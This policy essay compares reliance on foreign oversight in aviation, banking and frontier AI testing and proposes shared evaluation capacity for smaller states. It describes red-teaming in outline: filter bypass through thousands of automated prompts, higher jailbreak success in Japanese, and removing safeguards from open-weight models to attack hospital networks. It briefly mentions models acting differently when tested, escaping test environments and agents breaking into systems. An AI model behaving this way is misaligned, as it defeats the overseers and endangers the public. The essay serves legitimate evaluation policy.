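European validation of the 737 MAX added little protection because EASA depended on much the same information as the FAA. EASA had concentrated on the novelties that others pointed out, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical. Both authorities approved the aircraft and missed the same danger for largely the same reason.

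EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

Common standards didn't prevent the failure. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a staff report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months proved the regulatory system itself was flawed. Only Democratic staff wrote that report, but the inspector general and the joint reviewers also found serious weaknesses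 in the FAA's oversight.

One weakness was the rule for modified aircraft. The original 737 dates from 1967, and for each later version Boeing had to show only that the changed parts, and any parts they affected, met the requirements. The joint reviewers concluded that this worked for assessing separate changes but was inadequate for assessing their combined effect. The Department of Transportation's inspector general lists an update of the rule among its open recommendations.

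Other authorities were slow to stop relying on the FAA. The order that EASA adopted after the Lion Air crash told pilots how to respond but left MCAS in place. China and EASA grounded the aircraft without waiting for Washington, but only after the second crash. Grounding the aircraft required much less knowledge than certifying it. EASA acted before anyone had finished investigating, because the technical evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes.

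EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own assessment. It ran its own flight tests, audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and examined the whole flight control system. It found that a fault in one bundle of wires could make the tail stabiliser move on its own, so Boeing had to separate the wires. In EASA's simulator sessions, some failures had different effects from those Boeing had documented. After testing the effects of sensor failures, the agency also barred the 737 MAX from one kind of precision approach.

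Even then, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It disclosed this and promised to finish the work later, which is much better than letting readers assume it had checked everything.

Smaller states also used EASA's expertise. Ethiopia ran its own accident investigation but asked EASA to help read and analyse the flight recorders. In January 2021 the Luxembourg government's *EASA* notice passed on the agency's finding that the aircraft was safe. Luxembourg would have struggled to repeat the 20-month review, but by then it could rely on EASA's, which had tested Boeing's claims.

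The threat of liability was not enough to protect passengers. The two crashes had killed 346 people before Boeing agreed, in January 2021, to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

### Banking: letting banks estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the 1988 international standards, known as Basel I, supervisors put loans into broad groups with fixed risk weights. An unsecured company loan of €1 million had a weight of 100%, so at the basic requirement of 8% the bank needed €80,000 of capital. Within each group, a bank could charge riskier borrowers more interest without needing more capital.

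Basel II was meant to fix this. From 2007, a bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year and use that estimate to calculate the risk weight. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years. On paper, supervisors oversaw these models more closely than most governments oversee AI developers' tests.

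Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked the estimates against what happened in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach, moving their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and others whose did not, and it reported estimates for both.

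| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital based on fixed weights | Capital based on the bank's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |

Banks' estimates of loan risk were too low where a low estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and about right or slightly too high where it didn't. The banks charged higher interest on the riskier loans, which suggests that they knew which ones were riskier.

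Some firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, which allowed a cleaner comparison. For the same firm in the same year, banks reported a 22% to 29% lower chance of default when their capital requirement depended on that estimate. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also calculated that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for those loans.

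This bias can arise without fraud. A bank's risk estimate for an existing borrower did not fall significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The bias was larger in loans made after the reform, which suggests that the new incentives had made the models less reliable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working well once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. The bias was greatest where it was most profitable, for instance at banks that were short of capital.

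Two other findings are useful for judging AI developers. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, even though they put the overall risk too low. A model can therefore be technically good and still give a self-serving result. The bias was smaller for the few firms with an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

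The study covers one country during and after a financial crisis, but the gap appeared in all five years, and Behn and colleagues cite three papers that confirm their findings in other settings. Colliard (2015) recounts a more extreme failure in August 2007, when Goldman Sachs suffered several events in a row that should have occurred once every 10¹³⁵ years according to its internal models.

Deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue also protect banks from the full cost of their mistakes, which encourages them to take more risk than is good for the public. Supervisors had access to banks' models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters, so a modest bias was still hard to spot.

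Basel III, the next version of the standards, still lets banks use their own models but limits how much the models can lower their capital requirements. Its output floor, once fully in force, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The EU is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

Suppose a bank's assets come to €100 billion under the standard weights, which at 8% requires €8 billion of capital. If the bank's own models give €55 billion, it needs €4.4 billion without the floor and €5.8 billion with it. If the models give €80 billion, the floor makes no difference.

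The floor might not have reduced the German bias. Loans under the banks' own models had an average risk weight of 49.0%, about 80% of the 61.6% average for their other loans, so a 72.5% floor would not have applied. This comparison is rough because the two sets of loans differ, the floor applies to the whole bank, and Basel III also changes the standard weights. But a floor does not correct moderate underestimates, so a regulator that wants to find them still has to compare the estimates with outcomes.

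In a policy brief on their study, Behn and colleagues preferred simpler rules, arguing that more complexity was unlikely to make the financial system more stable. The output floor is a partial step towards simpler rules, because it uses a simple calculation to limit a complicated one. It resembles the combination of minimum precautions and deference that did best in the earlier delegation model.

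### What carries over to AI

| | Medicines under Article 13 | Boeing 737 MAX before the crashes | Banks' own models | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | The full file and the foreign report | Incomplete at both authorities | Broad, but hard to use | On demand for the EU, mostly voluntary elsewhere |
| Common standards | Yes | Yes, with a gap for combined changes | Yes, including what the bank must estimate | Few, and each developer sets its own thresholds |
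| Who pays for a mistake | The company can lose its approval | Boeing paid, but afterwards | Partly the public | Unclear for a catastrophe |
| Record of outcomes | Reports of side effects | A long accident record, but little for this model | Tens of thousands of loans | Some incidents, no catastrophes |
| Expertise kept by the relying body | Considerable in Switzerland | Too little on MCAS | Too little to catch the bias | Concentrated in a few institutes |

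Access to evidence is the hardest condition to reproduce. A drug company can't sell a medicine in Switzerland without approval, so Swissmedic can insist on the whole file. Most countries require no such approval for an AI model, so people may be using it on the day it comes out. If a small state asks for the developer's full test results, the developer can refuse and still sell there. The state has more leverage as a customer, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a model until it sees the evidence.

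Swissmedic's requirement for an identical file would be easier to copy. Before a ministry relies on a foreign test, it can ask the developer whether the model on sale is the version the testers used, and what has changed since. This would have helped with Claude Mythos Preview, whose newer version kept the old name. If the developer declines to answer, the ministry at least knows not to treat the test as current.

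AI models change too quickly for the timetables that the other fields use. German banks had to use their risk models for three years before supervisors would approve them, and no leading AI model stays current that long. A small state therefore can't wait for a long record on each model, and will have to rely more on the developer's record across several models.

Testing only what is new in each version would save time, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on this alone. The Code of Practice creates a similar risk by exempting models from outside testing if they are at least as safe as an earlier one. New tools, weaker filters and better planning might each look minor but together let a model do something dangerous. Testers can reduce the risk by running some tests on the complete system, including features the developer has not mentioned.

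Nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophe the way Behn and colleagues checked predictions of default. Their data covered 66,045 lending relationships in 2008 alone, whereas governments hope to prevent even one AI-assisted pandemic. But their method of comparing estimates that affect the estimator's own costs with estimates that don't could still be useful. A regulator could ask several developers to run the same dangerous-capability test on their own models and one another's. If companies regularly found less capability in their own models than others did, the regulator would have evidence of bias. Rivals may exaggerate each other's results, so the regulator would be wise to include a tester that doesn't sell models.

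An AI version of the output floor is feasible if the government chooses a simple trigger. For example, it could require biological filters on any model that outperforms human experts on a set of virology questions, even if the developer concludes that the model is below the developer's own threshold. Anthropic already has such filters, so the rule would matter more for less careful companies. The government would need to revise the trigger regularly, and choosing it would involve judgment as well as measurement, just as countries negotiated the 72.5% figure for banks rather than calculating it from a formula.

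A government can also prepare to stop using an AI model before it fully understands what went wrong, as aviation authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It can tell ministries and hospitals to disconnect the model, although it can't remove it from every computer in the world. To do this, it needs a list of where they use the model, someone with the authority to give the order and a way to keep essential services running. The aviation authorities waited until a second crash. A government could instead decide in advance to act after a serious near miss, such as a model breaking out of a test environment.

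## What a smaller state must be able to assess for itself

A government needs someone who can tell the minister that a fault in an AI model is serious, even if it can disconnect the model from its hospitals without having a laboratory. That adviser can use a good deal of other countries' work. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that in July Britain would publish its best practice on evaluating models. Inspect, the institute's testing software, is free and has more than 100 ready-made tests, according to hey.paris, a personal website that covers AI policy in Australia.

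### What nobody abroad can supply

Even a state that relies on others for every test of a model's general abilities must judge its own exposure, its firms' exports, how much risk to accept and how to respond to an incident at home.

Only a country's own organisations can report how often attackers hit them, which tests of AI models cannot measure. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

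How much risk to accept is a political question. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that the decision must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in Britain's arrangements is the lack of defined risk thresholds. Britain has this gap despite having one of the best-funded testing bodies in the world. A state with no testers could still set thresholds, because doing so depends more on ministers and parliamentary debate than on computers.

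A smaller state must also make its own decisions on export licences for local firms, since its national authority is accountable for each one it grants. If an AI agent gets into a water company's systems, the order to disconnect those systems has to come from someone with legal power over the company.

### Seven functions and what each one needs

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that everyone use the same three terms for levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, and grey-box access is between the two. A small state can buy black-box access like any other customer, and it can get white-box access to an open-weight model without asking permission.

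| Function | Skills | Access | Computing power | Legal right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and challenge a safety report | Statistics and experience of testing models | The report, and someone at the developer who answers questions | None | None to read it; a right to answers would help |
| Rerun selected tests | Software engineering | A paid account for the version on sale | Little, since the developer's computers run the model | Permission to probe safeguards, which terms of use may forbid |
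| Test open-weight models in full | Machine-learning engineering | The published weights | Two or more servers with AI chips | A licence that allows testing, and rules for storing dangerous results |
| Test national languages and infrastructure | Native speakers, and engineers who know the networks | A paid account and copies of real systems | Modest | The operators' consent, and protection under hacking laws |
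| Judge unlisted exports | Export law and some machine learning | The exporter's documents and, if necessary, the model | Modest | Power to require a licence for an unlisted item |
| Investigate incidents | Digital forensics | Logs from the victim and the developer | Enough to store and search the logs | A duty on firms to report, and power to demand logs |
| Advise ministers within days | Clear writing and a grasp of the evidence | The other functions' results, and the minister | None | A right to brief ministers directly |

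Reading a report well is the cheapest function, and the other six depend on it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes problems that an experienced reader can look for without running a single test:

- If the developer used the same tasks to draw out the model's ability and to score it, the score may be too high.
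- People in a comparison group may have had no internet access, or no reason to try hard.
- If the feared attacker is a novice, the test requests should be ones that a novice would write.
- A low score in one area of hacking says little about the others, because the institute found large differences between areas.

Rerunning a test can show whether the version on sale behaves as the report describes, but not the most the model could do. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can lead governments to underestimate a model and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small team should therefore publish its test budget beside every score.

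A small state can fully assess open-weight models, with the safeguards removed and without having to meet a developer's conditions. The main obstacle is hardware. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the team needs at least 13 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each. It can rent them for a few weeks.

A complete test also includes training the model further, as an attacker might. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked well as a safeguard, but further training could undo it, which a team that tested only the model as downloaded would have missed.

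Teams have to work quickly because open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in hacking ability through most of 2025, and are now four to seven months behind.

Foreign tests cover few languages. In June the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech, while the EU has 24 official ones. Before Australia's institute opened, hey.paris argued that it should test how AI in government services handles Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. A state can investigate all of these questions without early access to a secret model.

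A state must decide whom to trust with the results of infrastructure tests, because an attacker could use a list of weaknesses in the power grid. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that some national security tests may be open only to public bodies with authority to handle sensitive information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, expect some critical infrastructure to need checks by domestic firms that meet a high standard. A small state might have only one such firm, so it needs at least one official who can judge the quality of the firm's work.

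Judging an unlisted export mostly means judging the buyer, but it often also matters how much the model adds to what the buyer could download for free. If a local company wants to sell a model trained for protein design, an engineer can compare it with the best open-weight model on a few harmless tasks. A large advantage is a reason to examine the buyer more closely, while refusing a licence for a model with no advantage would achieve little. The team that tests open-weight models already has the baseline for this comparison.

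Investigating an incident depends on legal powers as much as on skill. Without a reporting duty, even an excellent forensic team may first learn of an attack from the press. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a letter on the UK Parliament website asked ministers what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. The Commons committee has since listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identified.

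Ministers need advice while they can still use it. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the next day he read MPs passages in which it said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that AI abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them. The institute said it "remain[s] highly uncertain" about this. Only people who already follow the evidence closely could write such a letter in time and say how confident they were.

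### What existing bodies have to work with

Public testing bodies vary enormously in size.

| Body | Resources | What it has tested or published |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing | More than 30 advanced models since November 2023, a report on trends, and free testing software |
| Evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office | 36 staff in July 2026 | The wider office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026 |
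| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million in 2026 | Tests with UK AISI of OpenAI's o1 and of Anthropic models before release |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in November 2025 | A closer partnership with UK AISI, announced in May 2026 |

The British staff and budget figures come from the AI Security Institute, and the count of models comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's whole workforce at roughly 100 in May and also gives the American budget. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The size of the European unit comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), published days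 before the unit's powers began.

Canada, Singapore and South Korea have institutes too, and they helped to found an international network of such bodies in 2024, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Canada has also announced a £1.1 billion national computing programme. That could make it cheaper to test open-weight models there, but Canada would still need people who know how to run the tests.

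Britain built its team quickly. The AI Security Institute reported at the time that the science department had one AI researcher in June 2023 and more than 30 technical researchers about a year later. Most small states would take longer, because Britain was recruiting from a city with a leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and could pay staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000 a year.

The British figures still give a rough idea of cost. UK AISI spends up to £660,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, including grants and the cost of building its own tests. Ten people at that rate would cost £6.6 million, while ten salaries at the top of the British scale come to £1.45 million. A small team that mostly uses other people's tests should cost somewhere between the two. Britain spends a little under £1 per resident on the institute. At the same rate, a state of five million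 people would spend nearly £5 million.

The institute's large team has found weaknesses that developers had missed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the team found more than a dozen that could have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release. The institute also published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

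In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, praised the "world-leading work" and technical capacity of UK AISI, but found that it relies on companies' goodwill and has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it identifies harm. The EU is closer to having such a regulator, but its evaluation unit has about a third of UK AISI's staff.

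A small state can't match either body, but it can avoid the British gap at little cost. If ten testers work inside the agency that already supervises security at hospitals and utilities, their findings reach someone who can order a repair. The testers would lose some independence, because the agency may not welcome evidence that its own rules have failed, so they should have the right to brief ministers directly.

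### Ten people and two weeks: an illustration

The case that follows is an illustration, and its state, developer and figures are invented. A state of five million people has a team of ten: three security testers, two machine-learning engineers, two specialists in the country's networks, a statistician, a linguist and a lawyer. A foreign company releases a model with strong hacking ability and publishes a report that makes three claims:

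- With its filters off, the model solves 70% of a public set of expert-level hacking challenges.
- Also with its filters off, it takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts.
- The filters on the public version block 99% of requests for help with an attack.

Two weeks is realistic for limited testing. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI estimated that light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. It estimated that standard tests with some manual work also take one to two weeks, and that the most thorough tests can take several weeks.

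| Days | Work | What the team could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read the report, compare it with any foreign test, and send questions to the developer | Gaps in the evidence, and enough for a first note to the minister |
| 3–6 | Run 40 of the public challenges on the version on sale | Roughly what an ordinary customer can get from the model |
| 3–9 | Send 300 varied harmful requests in the national language | Whether the filters work about as well as the developer claims |
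| 5–12 | Attack a copy of one hospital's network | Whether that network has holes that an AI model can find |
| 13–14 | Write the full advice | What to repair, what to buy and what to keep watching |

With 40 challenges, chance alone could move the measured score up to about 14 percentage points either way from a true score of 70%. The team could therefore notice if the public version scored 40%, but it couldn't tell 65% from 70%. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because the filters might have blocked some challenges, or the team might have used the model badly. The team should count refusals separately.

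The filter test gives a clearer result. If none of the 300 requests gets through, the team can be about 95% confident that the filters miss fewer than 1% of such requests. If 12 get through, the filters probably miss between 2% and 7%, well above the developer's figure. In that case, the team has found a weakness that an English test could have missed.

Even a safeguard that fails only 1% of the time gives limited protection. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 versions of a request would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can automate these attempts. UK AISI's testers sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax.

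For the hospital network, the team can get around the filters by using the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If that model breaks in, the hospital has a hole that the new and probably stronger model could also find. Ten failures in ten attempts wouldn't prove that the hospital is safe, because the open-weight model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and the new model might do better.

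Computing would cost little, since a successful attack on Zero Energy typically cost UK AISI $168 and the team could afford dozens of attempts at that price. The copy of the hospital's network is the expensive part. The team should build it in advance, because the attack won't happen by day twelve if the hospital and its lawyers first hear of the idea on day five.

The team would still have to take much on trust. It couldn't measure the new model with its filters off, so it would rely on the developer or an ally for the first two claims. It wouldn't know whether the company had protected the weights against theft, whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether the company will change the model the following week. It would also know nothing about how the company trained the model, but The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers don't receive that information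 either.

When planning defences, the minister can sensibly assume that the claim of strong hacking ability is true, because repairing old systems is worthwhile even if the company has exaggerated. The claim about the filters deserves more suspicion, because the company benefits if people believe it and the public suffers if it is wrong.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Ten people who can do this work are a large share of the available talent in a country of five million. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates in such countries waste scarce people and credibility on trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He wants them to work instead on defence against misuse, the economy and using AI well. He expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare.

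RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a related argument that Britain and Canada should concentrate on getting AI into factories, hospitals and armed forces, because most uses don't need the best model. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise mid-sized countries to invest only in AI capability they can afford and to keep spending on basic security, which still prevents many attacks.

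These are strong arguments against a small state copying UK AISI, because a test as hard to build as Zero Energy can lose much of its value almost immediately. A small team's report is also unlikely to change what OpenAI or Anthropic releases. Even at UK AISI, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

These objections are weaker against the functions described here, most of which are already part of defence or adoption work. A team that breaks into a copy of a hospital's network finds weaknesses that the hospital can fix. A health ministry that wants to use a chatbot for patients needs to know whether it works in the national language. Leicht mainly objects to attempts to steer foreign developers, which this kind of testing doesn't require. The RUSI commentary itself calls for Britain and Canada to test together, because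 people won't accept AI that they don't trust.

A state also needs some expertise to use anyone else's findings. When Britain founded its institute, the government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments need to develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly on AI. Wallich, a former adviser to UK AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that governments need to be able to interpret how AI systems behave, whatever regulation they have. UK AISI's April report on Mythos Preview was excellent, but a ministry could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it if nobody there could recognize the report's limits, such as the lack of active defenders in the tests.

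This reply justifies hiring a few skilled readers more easily than hiring ten testers. UK AISI and the think tanks that praise it also stand to gain if governments believe they need experts. A state that can afford only three people should probably start with one who can challenge a developer's report and brief a minister, one who knows the national networks and can lead an investigation, and an engineer who can rerun tests and help the export licensing office. The state could leave full tests of open-weight models to a larger country until it has the staff, since anyone with the weights can repeat the work later.

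## How smaller states could build and share that capacity

Even a team of three can run a good test if they don't have to write it themselves. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, divides a test into a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a scorer that marks the answers. A team in Tallinn could reuse a British procedure and scorer and supply its own tasks in Estonian. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect. The team would need an engineer's time and would pay the developer's ordinary charge for using the model.

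### Joint tests, and why testers get different scores

Even with good software, institutes can get different results from the same test. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public questions, using Inspect and a similar Singaporean tool called Moonshot. On school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams compared code and logs and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on its reasoning. With those differences fixed, Singapore measured 96.2%.

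The Americans and the British got different scores on a reading test because they deliberately chose different methods. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the Americans gave it detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and 73.3 when the British gave it basic instructions. A small team that gets a lower score than the developer should therefore check its own set-up before it disputes the developer's score.

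The three institutes belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members chose the new name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. France is the only EU state with its own seat, so the others take part through the EU.

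The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. France's institute added that teams with few resources should first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a lightweight test.

The network has published three joint exercises.

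| | November 2024 | February 2025 (language part) | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed, some open-weight and some closed |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for the fraud and data-leak tasks |
| Material | Maths, reading and general questions | More than 6,000 newly translated requests, many of them harmful | About 1,500 agent tasks on fraud and data leaks, plus hacking challenges |
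| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea; for hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU |

The February 2025 exercise shows how much native speakers can contribute. Singapore put the translated requests to both models, an AI judge marked the answers, and each institute then had people check the answers in its own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though some gaps were much larger. In Japan's own runs, attempts to override one model's instructions worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

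The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Most often, the model had opened with a warning but then given the harmful information, and the judge had accepted the warning.

Human reviewers differed too. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how someone might disable copyright protection, but only the English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to use. Canada's team pointed out that copying *The Waste Land* doesn't break copyright there, because T. S. Eliot's rights expired in 2016. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds on a second reading. But more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, rather than from how reviewers judged it.

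AI judges did worse in July 2025, when they had to follow everything an agent did. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and that both were usually too lenient. In the hacking tests, faults in the test machines interfered with 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, which may have made the models look weaker than they were. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed the results, but a newcomer shouldn't set its budget that low, since Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

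Taking part in a joint testing exercise doesn't necessarily teach a state to run a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada translated, checked answers and wrote analyses, but no document shows either of them running a model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten new fraud tasks that Kenya wrote among the sources for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyans who could best spot the mistakes in Kiswahili did not control the scorer.

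Money and size don't explain this division. Canada is rich but played a smaller part, while Singapore, with about six million people, helped lead all three exercises. We can't tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger part. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A new member would be wise to ask for both before it starts translating. It may have to wait for another exercise, because they found none published after July 2025.

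### A testing body that several states own

Ten states that could each afford ten testers could instead share an institute the size of UK AISI. Each would do better to keep a few people at home and pool the rest, so that it still has someone to read the results.

The nearest existing example of a joint testing body is the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office, which serves 27 states and can demand access to models. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm praises some of the office's staff but says that rigid pay scales, months-long hiring and recruitment by nationality make it hard to attract the best people. Germany passed a special law giving its innovation agency, SPRIND, looser rules on hiring and finance. The founders of a joint testing body could write similar freedoms into its treaty.

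Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 paper from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, makes the more ambitious proposal that mid-sized economies build leading AI models together. It is written from the position of Sweden, which can't build one alone. The effort would start with a small group in which each member contributes what it has. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity, researchers and finance, while others could bring chips or data. Distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on one model, has made this more practical.

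Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue mainly that joint owners of a model would decide how to train it and how fast to move on to the next one, while a state that only has access to a foreign company's model has no say in either. They acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power in operation in the United States, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer training techniques at the scale of the largest models.

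Leicht estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years and doubts that any treasury would pay its share. The yearly cost would be more than a thousand times UK AISI's annual budget. A joint testing body would give its members much less control, but they could afford it, and they would learn whether they can work together before anyone spends billions.

The Swedish proposal doesn't settle how members would divide the costs, protect secrets or share results. Two other papers help with those questions. The first, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), sorts the possible joint work of UK AISI and the AI Office by how closely the two should cooperate. It suggests joint tests of models already on the market and mutual recognition of results, but separate tests where the work needs sensitive information or special access. UK AISI holds companies' secrets,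 and developers may tell it less if it partners with the AI Office, a regulator that can fine them. Where methods are uncertain, the paper suggests that both bodies interpret the results separately, which lowers the risk that one mistake misleads everyone.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) deals with joint industrial projects. It recommends that members get access in return for what they contribute, that a supermajority approve major spending so no single state can block it, and that professionals make the technical decisions. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative. Airbus is a company with a balance sheet, launch customers and responsibility for delivery, while Gaia-X spent years on standards work and produced no rival to the American providers. A testing body would need a product as definite as Airbus's, such as a public report on every major model within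 a month of its release.

These ideas suggest the following rules, which no group of states has tried together for AI testing.

| Question | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | States vote on the budget and priorities, and the testers alone decide the findings | Otherwise a state could bargain away an awkward result |
| Who pays? | Each state pays by population, with a minimum fee | Equal shares would deter the smallest states |
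| Who sees secrets? | Named staff see company data, and each state keeps the weaknesses of its own networks | One leak could harm every member |
| Who gets results first? | All members at the same time, except that a flaw in one state's systems goes to that state first | The host country would otherwise have an advantage |

Suppose ten states with a combined population of 50 million run a body that costs £20 million a year. A member with one million people would pay £400,000 if the states split the cost by population, but £2 million if they split it equally.

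The Brookings principle of access in return for contributions needs one exception. Members that pay more could reasonably have their languages or hospital systems tested sooner. But if the body finds that a model helps people make biological weapons, it should also warn states that pay nothing, because an epidemic that starts there could spread to members.

### Four ways to get at the models

| Route | Who has tried it | What it costs | Where it breaks |
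|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Britain | Testers whose findings the company values | The company or its government can end it |
| Legal right to test | The EU | A regulator, and perhaps delayed releases | A company can stay out of a small market |
| Condition in public contracts | Untested as a way to examine advanced models | Officials' time, and perhaps fewer bidders | One small customer has little influence |
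| Data centres or supplies in exchange | The United Arab Emirates, for use of a chatbot | Land, electricity and investment | The company can't promise what its government forbids |

A voluntary agreement is the cheapest route for a state that already has good testers, but a state new to testing has little to offer in return. EU members already benefit from the AI Office's legal right to test, but a small state outside the EU has too few customers to rely on a similar law of its own.

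Public contracts deserve more attention as a way to oversee AI suppliers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain fields to AI from participating countries, to build up those countries' own AI industries. The same contracts could require suppliers to permit testing, hand over logs after an incident and announce every new version. Brookings notes that world trade rules limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. A testing clause that applied to every bidder would probably be easier to defend than a preference for local firms.

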